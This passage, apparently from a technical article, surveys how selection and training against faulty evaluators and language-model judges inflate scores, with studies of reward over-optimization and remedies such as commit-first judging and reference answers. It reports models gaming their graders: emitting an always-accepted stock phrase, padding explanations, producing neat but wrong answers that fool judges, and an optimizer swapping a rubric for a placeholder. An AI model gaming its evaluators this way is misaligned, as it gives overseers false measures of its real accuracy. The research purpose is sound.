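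|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.92 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.994 | above 0.999 |

On one attempt, the second person is almost five times as likely to pass as the first. After 100 attempts, both have almost certainly passed at least once, so a pass no longer distinguishes them. The number of attempts they needed still would distinguish them, since the first person needs 20 on average and the second about four, but a certificate usually doesn't record it.

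One can also ask how many of the accepted answers are right. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is right, τ the probability that the evaluator accepts a right answer, and *f* the false acceptance rate. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). For the first acceptance to come on attempt *k* and be right, the evaluator must reject the previous *k* − 1 attempts. Adding up the possibilities gives

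$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-s)^{k-1}a=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the evaluator accepts anything within N attempts. Dividing by it leaves *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right, which does not depend on N. For the person who is right 20 percent of the time, the share is 0.20/0.24, or 83 percent, whether they are allowed one attempt or a thousand. A rejection does not affect the next attempt, so an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first.

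In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same formula for AI systems that generate N answers and submit one at random from those the evaluator accepted. In this example, ten attempts raise the chance of submitting a right answer from 20 to 78 percent, but no number of attempts can raise it above 83 percent.

The share of accepted answers that are right stays constant across attempts only for one party and one level of difficulty. In a group where half the people are never right and half are right 20 percent of the time, 69 percent of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right. If everyone keeps trying until they pass, that share drops to about 42 percent. Among those who first pass on attempt 20, only about 5 percent have a right answer, because nearly everyone with any ability passed earlier.

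Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, saw this pattern in small programming tasks. They reran programs that had passed a benchmark's original tests on a much larger hidden set of tests. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and their accepted programs were more often wrong. If a wrong program did at least as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted answers to math problems and also found more false ones where the first acceptance had taken more attempts.

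Real attempts are rarely independent. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solves problems from one math benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. The measured rates give 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. False acceptances can also cluster on certain questions. If the 5 percent rate comes from an evaluator that accepts any answer on 5 percent of questions and makes no mistakes on the rest, the person who is never right will pass only those questions, even after 100 tries. The 0.994 figure applies when the evaluator has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting each attempt.

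### Learning from the verdicts

Learning from rejections can improve these numbers. If the person who was right 20 percent of the time studies until they are right 60 percent of the time, the share of their accepted answers that are right rises from 83 to 97 percent. But the verdicts can also show them which wrong answers the evaluator accepts.

Suppose 4 percent of a model's replies are an empty stock phrase that the evaluator always accepts. The rest are honest attempts, which the evaluator always judges correctly, and 20 percent of them are right. After each round, the model scales its use of each approach in proportion to that approach's acceptance rate. The evaluator accepts the phrase five times as often as an honest attempt, so the odds of the model using the phrase increase fivefold per round.

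| Round | Replies using the phrase | Replies accepted | Replies that are right | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 34% | 17% | 21% |
| 2 | 51% | 61% | 10% | 57% |
| 3 | 84% | 87% | 3% | 87% |
| 4 | 96% | 97% | 1% | 97% |

The evaluator doesn't change between rounds. Its false acceptance rate is an average over the wrong answers it receives, and by round four almost all of those are the one kind it can't reject.

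Egashira, Vero and colleagues produced this effect in real training runs in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task whose correct answers a program can compute, and deliberately added faults to the evaluator. When the evaluator also accepted answers that were close but wrong, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50 of 500. By then almost every answer earned the reward, so the models had little left to learn from, and their real accuracy stopped improving.

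In other runs, the evaluator accepted any reply containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy leveled off. When it was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports final accuracies of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent with a faultless evaluator. Moderate random errors mostly just slowed training, because no behavior reliably triggers them.

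An evaluator's initial error rate was also a poor predictor of final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues restricted the evaluator to accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate but reduced final accuracy, apparently because the models learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and similarly concluded that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Random errors can still be harmful. In one study they cite, Llama 3.1 8B's training collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30 percent of questions.

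The false acceptance rate can also rise without any exploitation. In another study in the survey, an evaluator with no reference answers rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but 17 percent of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more plausible.

### The over-optimization law of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-3 series, were the first to fit a formula to how quality rises and then falls under selection. Their evaluators were reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized answers for a small model's score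 and used the large model's score as the true reward.

For best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning (RL), they found

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

*R* is the gain in true reward over the original model's average. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized system's answers have moved from the original model's. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the optimized system to its probability under the original model, averaged over the answers the optimized system gives. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The coefficient α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts the rise. Both are fitted to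 data and depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of its training data.

For best-of-N selection, Gao and colleagues computed the divergence directly from the number of candidates:

$$\text{KL}=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Ten candidates give a divergence of 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, so *d* is 1.18. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in true reward is 1.18 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.18), or 0.83. On a logarithmic axis for N, the curve rises from zero at one candidate to 0.39 at two, then flattens to a peak of 1.00 at about 148. It then falls slowly, to 0.95 at 1,000 candidates and 0.66 at 60,000, while the score used to select candidates keeps rising. In general, the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when *d* = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the maximum gain.

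Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula is less reliable near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. RL also moved much further from the original model than best-of-N did for the same gain, so the same distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

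If errors were normal and independent of quality, the identity for *Q* would rule out any decline. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In their example, a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers still does so when the answers are far too long. In terms of the sum, the selected attempts have a large *B* that ordinary answers never had.

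The experiment's "true" reward was also a model's output, so the experiment could not capture any difference between that model and what people actually want. The law also describes averages over many questions, so a single question may not follow it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the selected answer was "A sponge" with 10 candidates, a description of a tornado with 100, and a pothole with 30,000. The large model rated the pothole higher than the sponge.

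### Later refinements

The formula for KL divergence turned out to be an upper limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the counterexample of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With N = 10, the best answer is almost always the good one, and the true divergence is 0.69, while the formula gives 1.40. The true divergence can never exceed ln 2, however large N is. The formula is accurate when every answer is very improbable and N isn't too large, which is more typical of long text.

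*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL version of the law also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments serve as the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which the 2022 law had left inside its coefficients. If a reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the optimized system may move by a divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

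$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

Beyond a divergence of about log *M*, further optimization brings no more real gain and risks a loss. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* but raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. The formula fitted the experiments closely, though they again used a large reward model in place of people.

The rise and fall also has a simple explanation when answers are either right or wrong. Yano and colleagues treat selection as a race between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score are normal, right answers have the higher mean (μ) and wrong answers the larger standard deviation (σ), right answers tend to win at first. As N grows, the wider spread matters more, and wrong answers overtake them at about

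$$N^{\star}=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma_{\text{right}})^2}\right)$$

If right answers score one point higher on average but the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is 0.4 points larger, the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes the highest-scoring right one at about 23 candidates. If the standard deviation is only 0.25 points larger, this takes almost 3,000 candidates. These are rough estimates, but they show how sensitive the turning point is to the evaluator's errors on wrong answers.

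Quality can rise before it falls or fall from the start, depending on where the evaluator makes its worst mistake. In an exactly computed example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10 when the worst mistake concerns a rare output. When that mistake concerns one that is already common, true reward falls from the start.

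### When selection yields no gain in quality

Heavy-tailed errors are the worst for selection because the higher a score is, the weaker it becomes as evidence of quality. Extreme values of these errors are rare, but much less rare than under a normal distribution. Suppose two attempts, one of quality 3 and one of quality 0, both score 20. The better attempt needed an error of 17, and the worse one an error of 20. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5, an error of 17 is about nine times as likely as one of 20, so the score is decent evidence of quality. At a score of 200, the better attempt is favored by more than 20 billion to one. But if the probability density of an error falls with the cube of its size, the better attempt is favored by only 1.6 to one at a score of 20 and 1.05 to one at 200.

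Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. Let *X* be the total error, independent of quality, with a sufficiently heavier tail. Then selecting only work that scores above a threshold *t* gives

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[Q\mid Q+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[Q]$$

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, the expected quality of the highest-scoring work approaches that of work chosen at random as the number of attempts grows. It instead increases without limit if the errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper bound.

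Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extend this to best-of-N selection when quality has a maximum. With normal errors, the quality of the selected work keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises and then returns to the average. If errors are normal but largest for bad answers, the selected work can end up worse than a random choice, the same kind of failure as in Yano and colleagues' race. Heavy-tailed errors can do even more harm when they depend on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the true goal is at its lowest when the measure is at its highest.

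Limiting KL divergence, the usual safeguard in RL, doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high score while staying almost identical to the original and performing no better. Best-of-N selection is less dangerous in this respect. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), its score can grow no faster than a power of log N for one broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

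Two studies give some evidence on how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined appeared light-tailed on ordinary text, though they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model with up to 32 answers per question. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all were in code generation. But 32 answers are too few to reveal a fault that affects one answer in 10,000, which a search with far more attempts would find.

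If true quality peaks at some number of attempts, one can stop near that number. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the best number, N, from examples with known true reward. It also tests a softer rule that favors high-scoring answers without always taking the top one, which reduced the losses. Setting either remedy requires some measure of true quality.

### Telling luck, exploitation and improvement apart

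A rising score looks the same whichever part of the sum caused the increase. Scoring the same work again and applying a held-out check can separate the parts.

| Reason the score rose | Same work, scored again | Held-out check |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Falls back toward its earlier level | No gain |
| Exploitation | Stays high | No gain, or a loss |
| Real improvement | Stays high | Gain |

In the example of ten new essays, the best one scored 1.33 points above average. Rescoring it would give a result 0.44 points lower on average, and that drop is the part of the gain due to luck. If a held-out check on the same scale confirms a gain of 0.44 points, the remaining 0.44 is due to exploitation. A single rescoring is noisy, so this works better as an average over many winners. If the evaluator has no random error, rescoring can't detect luck, but there may still be luck in which questions were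 on the test. Detecting that requires new questions.

The equivalent check for a pass mark is to ask for new attempts after the pass. The person who passed by trying many times will still pass only 5 percent of the time. Someone who has learned the subject will pass nearly every time, and so will someone who has found a flaw in the evaluator, though with wrong answers.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task with an exact held-out check. A model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that mattered. The program has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can work out which features those are. The faulty evaluator checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones.

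After 150 training steps, that evaluator's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. When the researchers trained the same model on the exact score instead, the true score rose to an average of 0.871, so the task left room for real improvement. The size of the damage varied across ten replications, but training on the faulty evaluator gave worse results than training on the exact score in all of them, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven.

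The explanations hadn't become unusually long, so a check on length would have missed the padding. Counting the cited features would have caught it, but only if someone had already suspected that flaw. The exact score revealed the problem without anyone having to guess its cause, because that score wasn't used in training. If the researchers had also used it to choose among many training runs, it would no longer have been an independent check.

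## Language-model judges under repeated selection

A language model can write an essay, grade it, and revise it in response. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. The model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, then rewrote the essay in a separate role. After five rounds, people with humanities backgrounds scored every version against the same rubric, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay.

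GPT-3.5's scores for its own revisions rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The human scores kept rising along with the model's only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and human scores for its later versions rose.

A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier rounds, scored the revisions much as people did. The inflation therefore depended on the history that the writer and judge shared. When the two saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though 23 essays are too few to rule out a small one. These results suggest having a fresh judge score each version, but this precaution fails once a model trains on the scores.

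### Training on the judge's verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them itself, without a reference answer. When it accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, training made answers like the accepted one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely. Zhou tested the model on 1,319 other problems before and after training, comparing each final answer with the known one.

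The judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy on the arithmetic problems went from 0.209 to 0.202. About four in five answers were still wrong. Five rounds of training gave much the same result.

Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made it a more lenient judge. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the wrong answers to 128 of the problems. It accepted 65 percent of those written before training and 89 percent of those written after, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

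Zhou also repeated the training with a reward for correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. Accuracy then rose by three percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

### How far a judge can overstate accuracy

As with repeated attempts at a test, the pass rate is *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the model's accuracy and τ and *f* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Subtracting the accuracy gives

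$$s-p=f(1-p)-(1-\tau)p\;\le\;1-p$$

The first term is credit for wrong answers, and it can't exceed 1 − *p* because *f* can't exceed 1. The second is credit wrongly withheld from right answers, which can only shrink the gap. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 96.4 percent of right answers and 65.1 percent of wrong ones. The pass rate was therefore 0.964 × 0.209 + 0.651 × 0.791 = 0.716, which is 0.507 above the accuracy. The gap could have been at most 0.791.

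| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning step by step | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The bound only restates the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The table uses the accuracy before training, so it also assumes that training doesn't lower accuracy. In the experiments, training took up more than 90 percent of the room allowed by the bound in the first two settings, about half in the third and none in the fourth. A model that is usually right has few errors for a judge to approve, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the model mostly fails, which are also the tasks on which a developer most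 needs to know whether it is improving.

Zhou created the low accuracy on purpose. In the main experiment, the model had to return a final answer and a short trace with its reasoning mode off, a setup few developers would use for arithmetic. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. When Gemma 3 12B both wrote and judged, the pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed about level in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, which judged its own work more strictly.

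A Google DeepMind experiment has neither limitation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with reasoning on, to solve competition-style math problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The trained model's accuracy rose to about 73 percent, then fell while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The researchers chose a judge weaker than the model it supervised to imitate a future in which older models oversee newer ones, so the result may not carry over to a stronger judge.

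### Choosing among sixteen programs

Selection can produce the same gap without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them all, then picked one that the judge had accepted. Hidden tests determined which programs worked. With one program per problem, the pass rate according to the judge exceeded the true rate by 0.20. With 16 to choose from, the difference grew to 0.588, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

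This judge accepted working programs more often than broken ones, so one would expect selection to help more than that. The judge may have been better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at telling working programs from broken ones for the same problem. Only the second ability helps in choosing among candidates.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing its top-scored answer achieved 21 percent of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved. This was partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, so two-thirds of the pairs were ties. Asking it to compare two answers directly achieved 61 percent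 of the possible improvement, against 21 percent with separate scores for the same pairs. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes both figures higher than they would be in ordinary use.

The size of the gap also depends on the judge's instructions. When Zhou had Llama 3.1 8B judge the same 16 programs per problem under two instructions, its pass rate was 0.106 below the true rate with the strict instruction and 0.722 above it with the lenient one. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) reports that restyling an answer without changing its meaning, using only 25 queries to the judge, typically raised its score by one to two points on a nine-point scale.

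### More judges and stronger judges

A natural defense is to require several judges to agree. Zhou combined three judges from different developers and accepted an answer only if all three did. The table shows their false acceptance rates on Qwen3-4B's answers in one of the three runs, along with the rate for a larger judge that wasn't on the panel.

| Judge | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
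|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| All three together | 43.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-14B (not on the panel) | 56.9 | 76.6 |

The panel did barely better than Llama alone. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47 percent, of the wrong answers. All three accepted 55 percent in this run and an average of 65 percent over the three runs. Qwen3-4B had trained only on its own verdicts, so its errors had become more likely to be accepted even by judges not used in the training.

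Training against the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which again took no part in the training, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

Judges share errors even when nobody is trying to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

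$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/4.13), and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 2.6 (1/0.391). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge matched the panel on this set of sentences and beat it on two others, in one case by 84.2 to 77.7 percent. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, although some of these items are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them too.

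Using a stronger judge helps more than adding judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. A judge model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and three leading models from different companies checked its grades. At regular intervals, the researchers computed the share of criteria for which Qwen had just begun to earn credit that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

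Both judges failed in similar ways, for example by giving full credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The true shares of wrongly credited criteria are probably higher, because a criterion was counted only if all three checkers rejected it, and Kohli's results suggest that leading models often miss the same errors.

Developers can also try to improve a judge by having a program rewrite its instructions, but that program also selects by a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that tested instructions for a code-quality judge and kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One version replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then output no ratings, and the scoring software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original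 judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

### Answering before judging

Zhou's remedy requires the judge to write down its own answer to the problem in a fixed form, such as "My answer: 42", before using the candidate's answer. The judge accepts the candidate's answer only if the two match. The candidate's answer can be visible from the start, because the remedy depends on the judge committing to its own answer before comparing them.

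Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer when uncertain, had little effect. In Zhou's test, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers under that instruction. On the same 128 problems, it accepted 1.2 percent under a similar instruction that required it to write down its own answer first.

The reason for the low figure is simple. Let *A* be the candidate's answer and *J* the judge's own. The judge accepts only if *J* = *A*, so if *A* is wrong and the judge accepts it, *J* must be wrong as well. Hence

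$$P(\text{accept}\mid A\text{ wrong})=P(J=A\mid A\text{ wrong})\le P(J\text{ wrong}\mid A\text{ wrong})$$

The false acceptance rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate on the problems the candidate got wrong. The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93 percent of the arithmetic problems when it worked alone, which puts the ceiling at about 7 percent. The observed rate is even lower because the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the candidate. If the right answer is 42 and the candidate says 48, a judge that miscalculates and gets 36 will reject 48.

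Under the other instruction, the judge accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. Given the ceiling, it would have accepted at most 7 percent if it had solved the problems on its own and then compared answers. Either it didn't do the working, or the answer in front of it influenced the result. Because a visible answer may influence the judge, a developer should measure its error rate under the conditions in which it will judge. In Zhou's test, the judge wrote the right answer 97 percent of the time with the candidate in view, and hiding the candidate completely gave the same false acceptance rate, so seeing the candidate did no harm when the judge had to write its own answer first.

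In the Gemma experiment, some of the improvement may come from having more room to do the arithmetic rather than from solving the problems before judging. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems first could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on. Zhou's comparison also favors the remedy because the model being trained had its reasoning suppressed and got about a fifth of the problems right, while the same model as a solving judge got nearly all of them right. The judge was in effect producing a good answer key, which it couldn't do for problems beyond its ability.

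Using the remedy as the reward during training prevented the inflation. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model did not learn to fool it. The model's accuracy at arithmetic did not change.

The guarantee is weaker for code because two correct programs can look completely different, so exact matching doesn't work. For these problems, the judge sketched its own solution before judging the candidate. With 16 programs to choose from, this reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.378 to 0.227. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which mostly couldn't solve the problems, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

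### A judge that makes the same mistake

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the remedy with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote programs for four small Python tasks, eight at a time. Half of each program's score was its pass rate on a set of visible tests, and half was the judge's rating. The two best programs were the starting point for the next eight, and after twelve rounds each run had produced 96 programs. Hidden tests then showed which ones were correct. Gozel counted a program as wrongly approved if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The visible tests contributed at most 0.5, so a wrong program also needed a fairly good rating from the judge to reach that score.

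In one task, the program had to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The usual method is to sort the intervals by where they start, then merge each one with the previous one if it starts no later than the previous one ends:

`current_start <= last_end`

The winning program in the experiment used a slightly different condition:

`current_start <= last_end + 1`

| Intervals | Correct condition | Winning program's condition |
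|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 3) | 2 ≤ 2 is true: merge to (1, 3) | 2 ≤ 3 is true: merge to (1, 3) |
| (1, 2) and (3, 4) | 3 ≤ 2 is false: keep separate | 3 ≤ 3 is true: merge to (1, 4) |

The merged interval (1, 4) contains 2.5, which is in neither of the original intervals. The mistake is easy to make when thinking of whole numbers, since none lies between 2 and 3. The visible tests included only the first kind of input, on which both conditions give the same result. The judge wrote that the "+ 1" would merge (1, 2) with (3, 4) and that the task required this, and it gave the program a perfect rating.

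In its developers' recommended setup, the judge wrongly approved 90 of the 96 programs in the first run and 93 in the second. When it had to write its own solution first, it wrongly approved none in either run, and the final programs were all correct.

The gap between score and correctness was already there in the first round, so the program-writing model was producing this bug before selection could have had much effect, and selection then kept it. A smaller and cheaper judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs, and the search using it ended with correct programs.

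On another task, reading durations from text, the remedy made results worse. In two runs without it, the judge wrongly approved 37 and 41 of 96 programs, but both runs ended with correct programs. In two runs with it, the judge wrongly approved 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed input it should have rejected, so programs with the same fault matched that solution better than correct programs did. One of the runs with the remedy ended with programs that had an average score of 0.99 but passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks, the same number as the judge's solution. The other recovered almost completely.

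This agrees with the ceiling on false acceptances. A judge's error rate may be 7 percent over a set of problems, but the ceiling is 100 percent on a single problem that it always gets wrong. Repeated selection on that problem favors whatever reproduces the judge's mistake. Nothing went wrong on the remaining two tasks under either setup, because the programs were correct from the start.

Gozel suggests checking in advance whether a judge can do the task, and asked each judge to solve each task three times. This test cost about 15 pence for the more expensive judge. Claude Haiku solved the interval task all three times, Claude Opus solved it once, and neither ever solved the duration task. If Claude Opus solves the interval task only a third of the time, the remedy's perfect result in both runs was partly luck, since two solutions would both be right only about one time in nine. Three attempts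 are too few to measure the rate precisely, so a developer would need more, along with hidden tests to check the solutions.

The experiment is small, with four short tasks, one program-writing model and at most two runs of each main setup. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so benefits if people believe that evaluators need assessing. However, Gozel published the tasks, the tests and the record of every program, so others can recompute the hidden-test results, and also reported the case in which the recommended defense backfired. Two of the hidden checks required behavior that the task descriptions didn't specify, but removing them didn't change any of the counts.

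### What evaluation software does by default

Gozel also examined the judge prompts that come with eight widely used evaluation frameworks: DeepEval, Ragas, Promptfoo, OpenAI Evals, Braintrust autoevals, LangChain, Arize Phoenix and MLflow. Three of the 27 configurations were for subjective tasks, where having the judge answer in advance makes little sense. None of the other 24 had the judge commit to its own answer first and then accept only responses that matched it.

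Nine of the prompts told the judge to work through the problem step by step after showing it the candidate answer. Zhou's judge accepted 72 percent of wrong answers when given a similar instruction. Gozel traced all nine to the same original prompt through a typographical error that had been copied along with it.

These are defaults, and many teams change them. The result is also less alarming than it sounds, because 13 of the 24 configurations give the judge a reference answer. Gozel still counts these 13 as lacking the defense, reasoning that the judge alone decides how to use the reference. But a reference provides much of the same protection as the judge's own answer, and it doesn't depend on whether the judge can solve the problem.

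### What a reference answer adds

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages with and without a reference answer. Without one, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings, and where the researchers had human verdicts for comparison, the changes were generally improvements. They recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without them.

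The benefit is large even for a recent leading model. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain kind of cell. A program computed the right answers from 45,441 records of real devices. Six AI systems produced 4,530 answers, about a fifth of them right, and three judges assessed these answers under different conditions. The table shows the false acceptance rates in percent.

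| Judge | With the reference answer | With the documents the system had retrieved | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3 | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0 | 25.6 | 58.0 |

Documents were a poor substitute for the reference answer, because nobody can verify a median over hundreds of devices from eight passages. Having the judge answer first would presumably not have helped, since it had no access to the full data. Claude Opus did worst on the system that queried the database directly, accepting 46.6 percent of that system's wrong answers without a reference and 0.8 percent with one. Without references, the two smaller judges gave the top rank to a system that had no access to any documents and was right only 4.2 percent of the time.

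None of these systems was optimized to score well with the judge, so the figures don't show how well a reference holds up under selection. References don't fully protect a judge, since Zhao and colleagues' judges had them and still accepted replies such as "Thought process:". A reference can also be wrong, and selection will then favor the error, just as it favored the judge's own error in the duration task. In a contract-review system, Wahi found that the optimizer had deleted correct rules from its instructions to match one corrupted label.

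### Tasks with many good answers

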